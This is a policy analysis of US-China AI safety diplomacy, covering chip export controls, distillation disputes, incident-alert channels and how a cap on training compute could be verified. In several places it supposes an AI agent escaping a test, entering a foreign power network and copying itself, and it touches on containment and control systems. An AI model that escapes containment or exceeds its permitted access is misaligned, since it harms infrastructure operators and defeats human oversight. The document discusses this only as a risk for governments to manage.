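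A government could best show that its fear of AI is sincere by offering to accept limits in a field where its country leads. China leads in open-weight models, so a Chinese restriction on publishing the most dangerous ones would be hard to dismiss as a trick to slow the Americans. An American offer to cap the country's own data centres would be equally persuasive in Beijing, because the United States leads in computing power. Chinese demands to lift chip controls and American demands to stop copying American models are weak evidence of fear of AI, because each government would want these things anyway.

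China has often asked the United States to relax its chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. A government adviser quoted in *Deep mutual distrust* says Beijing may no longer feel the need to set this condition, because Chinese companies have released so many good models since April. Dropping it would suggest that Beijing wants the talks for their own sake, though the evidence would be stronger if China still needed the chips as badly as before.

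### Two words that cause trouble

The breadth of the word *anquan* makes American suspicion worse, as two headlines about Chen's essay show. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) sounds like something an American safety researcher might welcome, while Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) sounds like censorship. Both headlines are accurate. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) explains that the ministry fears cheap, persuasive AI writing could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

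Suppose China asked the United States to help trace an AI *anquan* incident in which thousands of fake accounts were spreading rumours. American officials might agree if the rumours were about a bank failure, but they would refuse if the accounts belonged to exiles writing about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. Because *anquan* covers both cases, they have to search every Chinese safety proposal for political content. Their critics in Congress can also call almost any agreement a deal to help Chinese censors.

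American officials also give Beijing reason to doubt what they mean by "risk". In June 2026 Bessent said that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of AI, according to a report on Senator Jim Banks' website (2026). Much of this language is meant for American voters, but Chinese officials can read it too. If China's success is the biggest risk, an American proposal to reduce AI risk sounds in Beijing like a proposal to hold China back.

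Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). *Deep mutual distrust* suggests the opposite, that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in fields where it thinks it is behind. For example, Beijing has refused to discuss nuclear reductions while the American arsenal is so much larger.

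If Bessent is right, a wider lead would make China keener to talk, but if China avoids negotiating from weakness, a wider lead would make it less willing. The talks resumed in 2026 just as Chinese models were improving, which fits the second theory, but also just after Mythos appeared, which fits Bessent's.

### How Taiwan can stop talks about something else

Two governments that believed each other's fears about AI were sincere could still stop discussing them because of an unrelated dispute, a practice diplomats call linkage. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it was suspending arms-control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries had held one round, in November 2023. China had no complaint about the talks themselves, but suspending them was an easy way to punish Washington for the sales.

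Both China and the United States have called off talks because of disputes between them. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks and suspended talks on climate change, a danger both countries share. In February 2023 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese balloon had flown over the United States.

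Emergency channels can fail for the same reason. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China also put off arms-control talks and high-level military visits. An emergency channel should help explain such an accident, but Chinese leaders were too angry, or too unsure what had happened, to use it. An AI accident could have the same effect. Xiao warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts.

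Several such disputes could disrupt the AI dialogue. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to good relations. The first round of AI talks also took place within the trade negotiations, so if those broke down over tariffs, the same officials would be handling both the dispute and the AI dialogue.

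The dialogue has survived so far. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. China called the charge groundless and threatened to retaliate if the United States punished the companies, but Bessent and He Lifeng still met 12 days later. This is encouraging, though both presidents wanted a successful summit that month, which gave them a reason to keep talking. A large arms sale to Taiwan in a year with no summits would be a harder test.

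### Talking in order to learn

Some former American officials defend the talks without assuming any goodwill. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that talks were a matter of "self-preservation" because they let the United States see where China is going with AI and where it is succeeding and failing. If the United States refused to talk, she argued, Americans would not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

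One objection is that China also learns from these exchanges. If an American scientist tells a Chinese official which tests a model failed, the official learns where that model is weak. The United States may also have more to lose, because its models are more advanced.

The Chinese government is more secretive than the American one, so Americans probably learn more from an hour of conversation than from published documents. A Chinese official can learn a lot about American AI from congressional hearings, lawsuits and the companies' own reports. An American has much less to read about how Beijing would respond to an escaped AI agent, or which official would decide. Americans learn less from conversation when the answers are scripted, though even a script shows which subjects the government is willing to discuss.

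The exchange is also partly cooperative. If American officials learned that Chinese laboratories had no reliable way to shut down a runaway agent, they would gain an advantage, but they would also have a good reason to help. Chu's argument is most useful for persuading sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials who read that Americans want to find vulnerabilities to exploit will have one more reason to say only what they have prepared.

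## How do chip controls, disputes over model training and divided bureaucracies get in the way?

Even if the American and Chinese governments believed each other about the dangers of AI, they would have to discuss those dangers while the United States was trying to hold China back. American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, and American officials accuse some of those companies of compensating by copying American models. The officials who conduct the talks also have little control over the agencies that can test a model or act on a warning.

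### What the United States restricts

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American technology requires an export licence. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the purpose is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need to develop and run frontier AI for military and civilian uses.

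At the end of 2026 the best chip that a Chinese company can legally buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for such chips, but in January its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with a case-by-case review. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and proof that American customers have enough chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

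A Chinese company can't avoid the controls by opening an office abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other people's data centres, but BIS restricted this on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Data centres that were already providing that much have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because BIS fears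 that buyers there will pass them on to China.

### Why China objects

BIS released the new rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of their meeting. China's foreign ministry said the restrictions ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A month earlier, it had protested when Washington ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI (China Economic Net, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

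Beijing can object to US export controls not only because they block chip purchases, but also because the United States wants China's help in making frontier AI safe while trying to make it harder for China to build frontier AI at all.

American restrictions also affect safety researchers. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, BIS put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a founding member of CnAISDA, on the Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, notes that the listing would make it awkward for the academy to take part in talks. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese participants at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 complained more about export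 controls and such listings than about tariffs. The participants' most frequent request was for Washington to take companies off its lists.

China weakens its objection by using export controls itself. It has restricted exports of rare earths, and in October it proposed controls on some AI technology for hacking.

### Have the controls worked?

The controls have slowed AI development in China and made it more expensive, but they haven't stopped it. Chinese engineers told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one rated them below the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Engineers also have to spend time adapting their models to Chinese chips.

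Chinese companies cope with chip controls in two ways. The first is to link large numbers of weaker chips. Huawei's newest system links up to 8,192 of them, which helps with training but does less to reduce the cost of running a finished model. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. The second is to use Nvidia chips abroad. According to Graylin, Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips that they access through offshore partners.

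Supporters say the controls are buying time, citing projections made for Congress that China won't produce its own equivalent of the H200 until 2028. Critics reply that a future president can repeal the controls, but the Chinese chip industry that grew up in response will remain. Graylin accepts both arguments and thinks further tightening will achieve less and damage trust more.

Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported. The low orders only weakly support the critics, because Beijing may have discouraged companies from buying chips they wanted. Graylin's evidence also dates from before the November rule, which restricts the offshore computing that Chinese frontier developers rely on. If BIS can enforce the rule, the controls may hurt Chinese developers much more in 2027 than they have so far.

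### Can they discuss safety without discussing chips?

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the New York talks on 20 September excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc notes that Beijing had asked more consistently for these controls to be reopened than for anything else. China nonetheless agreed to the incident channel that week, and Xi met Trump in November despite the new rule. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union while it and its allies were restricting sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc.

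Talks about emergency warnings can reasonably leave out chips, because a country benefits from hearing about an escaped AI agent however many chips it has. But a limit on training frontier models would probably have to specify how much computing power each country could use. Chinese negotiators would then ask why they should accept a common limit on top of US chip controls, which would bring chips back into the talks.

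Several people at Chinese AI companies told Graylin that chip controls make AI less safe, because a company short of chips will test its models less thoroughly. This is possible, but testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it. Graylin also found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as complying with rules, so they would probably use most of any extra chips to build and run stronger models.

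American officials, by contrast, see chip controls as good for safety. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, chip controls that preserve this lead also improve safety, and trading them for a safety agreement could leave Americans worse off.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

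Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents to find out how common it is to train Chinese models on the output of American ones. Its report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to companies with few chips because an American model has to solve a hard problem only once, and a Chinese team can keep reusing the answer.

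In July, American officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu to discuss distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and warned that some of it might be intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is common and legal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and pointing out that the technique is common doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies broke those terms.

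The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters' documents don't resolve the disagreement. They show that distillation is widespread, but the projects they describe in detail are small. Distillation also can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. Better evidence may come if American companies learn to block distillation, because the gap should then widen if the American official is right.

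Cooperation on safety is difficult because testing a model and copying it require much the same access. A researcher who wants to know how often a model lies may have to ask it thousands of questions and keep the answers, preferably with its reasoning. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team needed only about 5,000 answers. An American company that gave Chinese testers this access would also be giving them training data. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider access necessary for a serious safety assessment, while in Washington the same request can sound like an attempt to get American technology.

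The suspicion is stronger because some of the copying has a military purpose. Another Reuters review found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

Some safety knowledge, such as a description of an incident or a list of behaviours to test for, is much easier to share because it needn't contain any of a model's answers. But the thousands of examples a company uses to teach its model to refuse dangerous requests are themselves training data, and they could show an attacker what the model has learned to recognise.

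### Who can test, and who can decide?

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the people who understand frontier models are seldom the ones with the power to act.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Beijing-AISI |
| Stopping a public launch | No agency has a general power | Cyberspace Administration |
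| Controlling technology exports | Commerce Department | Commerce ministry, which higher bodies can overrule |
| Leading the AI talks since September | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng |

CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI can't block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. It has since published an assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, so the pause was either short or incomplete. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office are competing for control of the voluntary tests that Trump ordered in June.

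China's regulator has more power over companies than Shanghai AI Laboratory does, but the regulator's launch tests mainly cover content. The laboratory is better at testing frontier models, but Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand a company's unreleased model or that its test results affect approval. It also builds its own models, so it would be judging competitors. Its director, Zhou Bowen, now leads TC260's working group on AI safety standards. If the regulator makes those standards compulsory, his role may help bring the laboratory's expertise into rules that companies must follow.

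When the US and China had agreed only to talk, Asia Society warned that support from the two presidents would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies could evaluate models, agree on thresholds and follow up. The September agreement created the channel, but neither government has since announced which agencies will do that work.

### One alert, from a company to Beijing

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, the American company's lawyers would want to know whether reporting this amounted to confessing to a crime. The first delay might therefore come before any government heard about the incident.

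If the company calls CAISI, experts there can probably work out what the agent can do, but they have no authority to warn Beijing. Bessent's Treasury Department leads the dialogue, so its officials would expect to be consulted, as would the cyber agencies. Intelligence officials might object to sending technical details that could reveal how the United States breaks into foreign networks or what it already knows about China's power grid. Agreeing on the wording could take until Saturday afternoon.

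The alert then has to reach someone in Beijing who can act on it. If it goes to the commerce ministry, the official on duty can't order a power company to disconnect its computers. He has to find colleagues in the Ministry of Public Security, the industry ministry or the internet regulator, and each may expect another to take charge. The Ministry of State Security will want to know whether the story of an escaped agent is a cover for an American attack. Shanghai AI Laboratory could help judge this, but it would need information about an American company's private model, and the company may refuse to share much for fear of distillation.

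China's top leaders would have to answer a question this serious. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior role in the Party commission that oversees the internet regulator, so a report from the regulator could reach Xi quickly. A report from trade officials would go through He Lifeng and might arrive separately, with a different account of what had happened.

A Chinese company's warning to the United States would meet similar obstacles. It would probably go first to the internet regulator or the industry ministry, neither of which leads the talks with Washington. Officials who had practised the procedure might be able to pass a warning in either direction within a few hours. A first attempt might take days, and an agent that can copy itself could do a great deal of damage in that time.

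### Why trade officials run the talks

Bessent and Greer led the US side at the New York meeting, held at JPMorgan's headquarters, and He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang led the Chinese side. None of the four is an AI specialist, but the arrangement has advantages. Bessent has direct access to Trump. He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo and has allies in China's planning agency, whose influence over AI is growing. The two men also meet regularly to prepare for summits, so AI can stay on their agenda without a separate diplomatic effort each time.

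The US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, ended when Biden left office. Asia Society mainly blames the lack of institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models. The history of the US AI Safety Institute partly supports this explanation, because its technical staff gave the Trump administration a reason to keep it, renamed CAISI. But Trump's officials may simply not have wanted to continue Biden's talks.

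The trade channel is still poorly equipped for technical talks, because the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI and Bessent's staff is small. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department controls both the chip rules and CAISI. Bessent had voiced disagreements with the department over chip restrictions, though after Shenzhen he said all officials were following Trump's instructions. A Chinese negotiator therefore can't be sure that Bessent could deliver a concession on chips, or even an exchange between technical experts.

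A trade dispute can also easily affect the AI talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. That is about five weeks before the deadline for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies.

Trade negotiators also tend to withhold concessions until they get something in return. That makes sense in talks about soybeans, but a warning about an escaped AI agent loses most of its value within hours. If officials begin to bargain over information about accidents, the channel will fail to deliver warnings in time to be useful.

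A scientist on either team would be a sign of change. Asia Society suggests watching for Zeng Yi, whose presence would indicate that Beijing wanted a more technical discussion.

### What the military won't discuss

The US and China both want the military advantages of AI, and neither wants to reveal its capabilities, which limits what they can discuss. American officials plan to keep secret how good at hacking a new model must be to trigger a government review, because publishing that threshold could expose US cyber capabilities. This secrecy makes it hard to negotiate a common threshold with China. The Chinese army has its own system for finding useful civilian AI, which the ministries that conduct the talks don't control. In February 2026 both governments declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries endorsed at a summit in Spain.

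The two governments have kept some military questions in a separate channel. In September they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Separating the channels could keep a dispute between the armed forces from disrupting the AI dialogue, but officials would need to know which one to use if a military drone's software failed.

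The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was possible because it didn't require either military to give up anything it wanted. But with drones and cyberattacks, the side that waits for a human decision may lose. Each country would want to check that the other was also waiting, which would mean examining the software inside the other's weapons.

Hacking, the most urgent subject, raises the same problem in the civilian talks. Both governments have reason to fear AI that can break into computers, but their intelligence agencies want to use it as well as defend against it, which makes hacking one of the hardest subjects for them to discuss in detail.

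## What could the two countries do together without trusting each other?

American and Chinese officials may be unable to discuss hacking in detail, but rivals have shared safety methods for dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without authority from detonating a nuclear weapon. The Americans benefited whether or not they trusted the Soviet government, because a bomb that a rogue officer couldn't set off was less likely to start a war by accident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) adds that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

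The comparison with AI is only partly encouraging. The lock worked, and it was separate from the explosive, so installing it didn't make a Soviet bomb more powerful. Nobody has a working method for controlling superintelligence that they could share, and many AI safety methods also improve the product. Training a model on people's feedback, for example, makes it less likely to say something harmful but also much more useful. Governments also owned the nuclear weapons and could order engineers to fit the locks, whereas companies own most advanced AI models. Some AI models can also be downloaded, which lets users remove the safeguards themselves.

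### Which safety research can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues propose judging any joint safety project by four risks. The project could make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival in particular. It could reveal secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. Or it could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They apply this test to four areas of research.

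| Area | What the partners would do | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims about models, chips or data centres | Inspectors learn about a site's security; a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agree on definitions, procedures and good practice | A country shapes the standards to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Share computers or software for safety research | A partner uses them to build stronger or harmful models |
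| Evaluations | Develop tests of what models can do | The tests reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

Verification is a good candidate for cooperation because a verifier only has to confirm what someone has already claimed. If a company names the data it used to train a model, the verifier only checks whether that is true, and so learns much less than an investigator who had to find out what the data were. The partners can also limit what a verifier sees. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed countries to fly over one another's territory, but only with certified cameras and sensors of an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws, to guard against back doors.

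Protocols suit this kind of cooperation because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident without showing each other a model. Their new incident channel still lacks such a definition. They could also agree on how to protect a model's parameters from theft while keeping their own defences secret. But standards can favour whoever writes them. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organisations pushed through international telecommunications standards that suited them, which China then applied to foreign companies. Bucknall and colleagues consider this an exception and think the most important standards bodies still work well.

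Sharing computers is riskier than sharing software, since a computer that can run a large safety experiment can also train a dangerous model. The British AI Security Institute, for example, has published a tool called Inspect that anyone can use to test AI models.

Sharing evaluations is risky because testers look for ways to get the most out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A shared test that included a technique like this would help the rival's engineers too. A test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants to build that skill a score to aim for. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

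Bucknall and colleagues show which research is easiest to share, but leave the benefits of sharing it to later work. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks that ways of testing for dangerous new capabilities would be among the most valuable things to exchange. His rule is to share methods that add far more safety than capability. If a method made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. The rule is sensible, but like the 45° law, it requires comparing safety with capability, and nobody has a common unit for the two.

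A good compromise would be to share tests of the systems that contain a model instead of tests of the model itself. Bucknall and colleagues think collaborating on these monitoring and control systems carries less risk. Sheehan raised a similar idea at a Brookings Institution discussion in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), when he asked how to build test environments that can contain today's models. After the break-in at Hugging Face, American companies need to know how to do this at least as much as Chinese companies do.

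### Do the same words mean the same thing?

Sharing methods is easier if both countries worry about the same dangers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers who knew both languages read the originals and marked 430 passages about risks or ways of governing AI. They called the overlap on a topic strong if most or all of the passages agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views. Two researchers rated each topic separately and then discussed any disagreements.

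| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lack information; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Fragile systems; bias; models nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing, including simulated attacks; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

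Agreement is strongest on goals that are easy to endorse. Limits on computing power, which a treaty on frontier AI would probably need, are among the areas of weakest agreement.

Even moderate overlap can hide a difference in meaning. On chemical weapons, Biden's 2023 order addressed how much AI would help someone build one, compared with what that person could do without it. CAICT put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. An American tester would therefore check whether the model's instructions work, while a Chinese tester might check only whether the model discusses a forbidden subject. A model that refused every question containing the word "sarin" could do well on the Chinese test and badly on the American one.

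Registration is another example. Biden's order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. China's filing rule covers models offered to the public, whatever their size, so a company would have had to report a huge internal model only in the United States and a small public chatbot only in China.

The study is also out of date. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and their American evidence relies heavily on Biden's revoked order. They found only some concern in the Chinese documents about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but TC260's 2026 framework discusses both at length. Chinese documents have probably moved closer to the American ones of 2024, which American policy has since moved away from. The two countries may still agree on testing before release, because Trump's June order called for companies to do it voluntarily.

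### How could they check a limit on training?

To see what verification would involve, suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would use more than 10²⁷ operations to train one model, ten times the level at which Biden's executive order required developers to report a training run. Neither government has proposed a limit on training.

Each country would first declare its large data centres and how many AI chips of each type they contain. Companies would also declare every large training run, with its start date, the chips used and the total number of operations.

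The other country would then check the number of chips. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they are too imprecise for an accurate chip count. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, for example, has a wide range. Inspectors would therefore have to visit, compare a sample of serial numbers with sales records, and check that nobody had moved the chips.

Counting chips isn't enough, because the same chips can train a model or answer users' questions. If chips run at about 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, Horinger would need about a year to reach 10²⁷ operations, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 would need less than four weeks. Inspectors who visited Colossus 2 once a year could easily miss a forbidden run, so the chips, or sealed devices attached to them, would have to record how much work the chips did. They would also regularly record a fingerprint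 of the model in training, which is a short code calculated from the model's parameters that nobody could use to reconstruct it.

Finally, inspectors would compare these records with the company's declaration. They would pick a few moments in the run at random and have a secure computer repeat a short stretch of the training. If the result matched the recorded fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences between chips, the company had probably trained the model as it said. The inspectors would learn how many chips there were, how much work the chips had done and whether the fingerprints matched. They wouldn't need to see the parameters, data or code, though they could still learn a lot about the building's security from a visit.

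Random checks work well against cheating at a declared site. If a company had falsified the records of 5% of its chips, inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. But there are other ways to cheat:

- **Hide the chips.** A secret run of 10²⁷ operations in six months would take about 160,000 H100s and more than 200 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide in one place. But a company might divide the chips among 20 ordinary-looking data centres and accept slower training.
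- **Divide the training.** A company could train a model to just below the limit, call the result a new model and carry on. The agreement would have to count all the computing power that went into a model, including its predecessors.
- **Go abroad.** A company could rent chips in a country outside the agreement.
- **Tamper with the devices.** A government could alter the devices that keep the records, or build in a secret way to fool them while helping to design them.
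- **Need less computing power.** Distillation and better algorithms would let companies build stronger models within the limit, so the two governments would have to lower it regularly.

Only some of this system exists in 2026. Outside researchers already find large data centres from satellite images, and some chips can produce a signed report of the firmware they are running. But inspectors from either country might not trust a report signed by a chip from the other, such as a Huawei or Nvidia chip. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals for devices that would work with any make of chip, but in 2025 they called methods for verifying the use of computing power "nascent". The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 still lists proof from hardware as something to "explore". Neither country has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres.

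The two countries could test a method for verifying a limit on AI before they agreed on the limit itself. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments, and a treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force two years later. For AI, a few hundred old chips in a third country such as Singapore would be enough for a first experiment, in which engineers from each side could take turns trying to cheat.

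At the Brookings discussion, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked whether arms control was the right framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He preferred to start with standards and guidelines. Although his objection is a good reason not to expect a treaty soon, it is a weak reason to delay research on verification, which would supply some of the missing data. Governments that waited for a crisis would have no tested method to use.

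### Open weights and hidden research

Open-weight models are easy to inspect but hard to control once they are published. If a Chinese company published a model it had promised to withhold, American officials could download it and know at once that the company had broken its promise, but by then anyone else could have downloaded it too. Those people could also train the model further on their own chips, and inspectors could not check them all.

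An agreement on open weights would therefore have to apply before developers publish them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends that testers try retraining a model for harmful purposes before anyone releases it. It describes careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest for users to remove. But filtering doesn't guarantee that a model will lack dangerous abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept nearly nine tenths of its hacking score after the company filtered its training data.

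The World Internet Conference suggests releasing open models in phases, based on how dangerous they are, and keeping records of who uses and redistributes them. Phased release is practical, and Z.ai has already tried a two-week version. Records of use would cover the websites that distribute a model, but not people who pass on copies privately.

Research is even harder to verify. A discovery that makes training ten times cheaper might fit on a few pages, and testing it might take only a modest number of chips. Devices on chips would record the calculations but not what anyone had learned from them. Verification checks claims, so it can't reveal an idea that nobody has declared. The two countries could protect employees who report violations and let inspectors interview researchers, though a Chinese engineer would take a great risk by speaking freely to an American. They could also set the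 limit well below the dangerous level, so that one secret discovery wouldn't be enough to reach that level. That would give up more of the benefits of AI, and nobody knows how large the margin should be.

### What could they start now?

Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own AI for its own security. The two sides would exchange warnings about new dangers and advice on how to test for them. A binding agreement would be welcome but isn't necessary for this approach, and he doesn't expect one soon.

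Sheehan argues that the exchange doesn't require either side to believe the other. A Chinese official who says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously" may be lying, but someone who has never thought about the risk will struggle to answer detailed questions about it. The Americans would learn how well Chinese officials understood the danger, even if they couldn't be sure what Beijing would do about it. Sheehan also thinks the United States could learn from China's system of registering and testing models, without copying its censorship. He thinks the United States should end the exchange if China treats safety as something to trade for chips.

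The plan works best for precautions that a country would want whatever its rival did, such as stopping its own AI agents from escaping. It does little about the assurance problem, in which each country would hold back a dangerous model only if it expected the other to do the same. If China went ahead anyway, Americans might even be worried to know that Chinese officials understood the danger. Sheehan accepts that the plan may not be enough and that governments may have to adapt quickly.

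Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, proposes a longer list of joint work, grouped by three kinds of risk. She would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists, which threatens both governments. The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure that neither side's AI should attack, and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber operations. For AI systems that malfunction, she proposes a joint technical group that would meet regularly to compare tests, ways of grading risks and rules for releasing models. The third kind covers effects on society, such as harm to children and lost jobs. She thinks this may be the least sensitive subject and the easiest place to show goodwill.

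Xiao also wants each country to name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and to give scientists safe places to meet, online or in third countries. These steps would cost little and could save hours in a crisis. The promise not to attack certain infrastructure is weaker, because a government can deny responsibility for a cyberattack, and intelligence agencies may want access to a rival's power grid in case of war. Talks about children and jobs could build habits of cooperation but would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control.

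Some of her advice is for the governments themselves. She says Beijing has not publicly explained what it wants from the dialogue, which lets Washington set much of the agenda. She also asks both sides not to impose new restrictions just before they meet. Washington ignored this advice in November with its new rule on chips.

The World Internet Conference proposes work in five areas, and its plan is meant for every country:

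1. Testers would describe their methods and results in the same way, then run joint tests and perhaps eventually accept one another's results.
2. Outsiders would check whether companies keep their safety promises, first from documents, then from the behaviour of models and finally by technical means.
3. Countries would report incidents and near misses in a common format, with named contacts and deadlines, and practise their response together.
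4. Developers would give agents traceable identities, limited permissions and a way to stop them, and release open models in phases.
5. Richer countries would help poorer ones to get, use and maintain tools for testing AI.

Joint exercises are the best of these ideas for the United States and China. The report cites a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 that tested how countries would share information and move staff during an epidemic. An AI version could use a fictional company and a fictional agent, so neither side would have to reveal a real weakness. It would quickly show whether anyone in Beijing could be reached by phone on a weekend.

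If countries accepted each other's test results, companies would save money, but they could also choose the easiest tester. The report leaves the hardest decisions open. For example, it says that countries need criteria for escalating an incident but doesn't propose any. American officials may also be wary of a plan from a conference based in Beijing, although the two governments could still borrow parts of it for their own dialogue.

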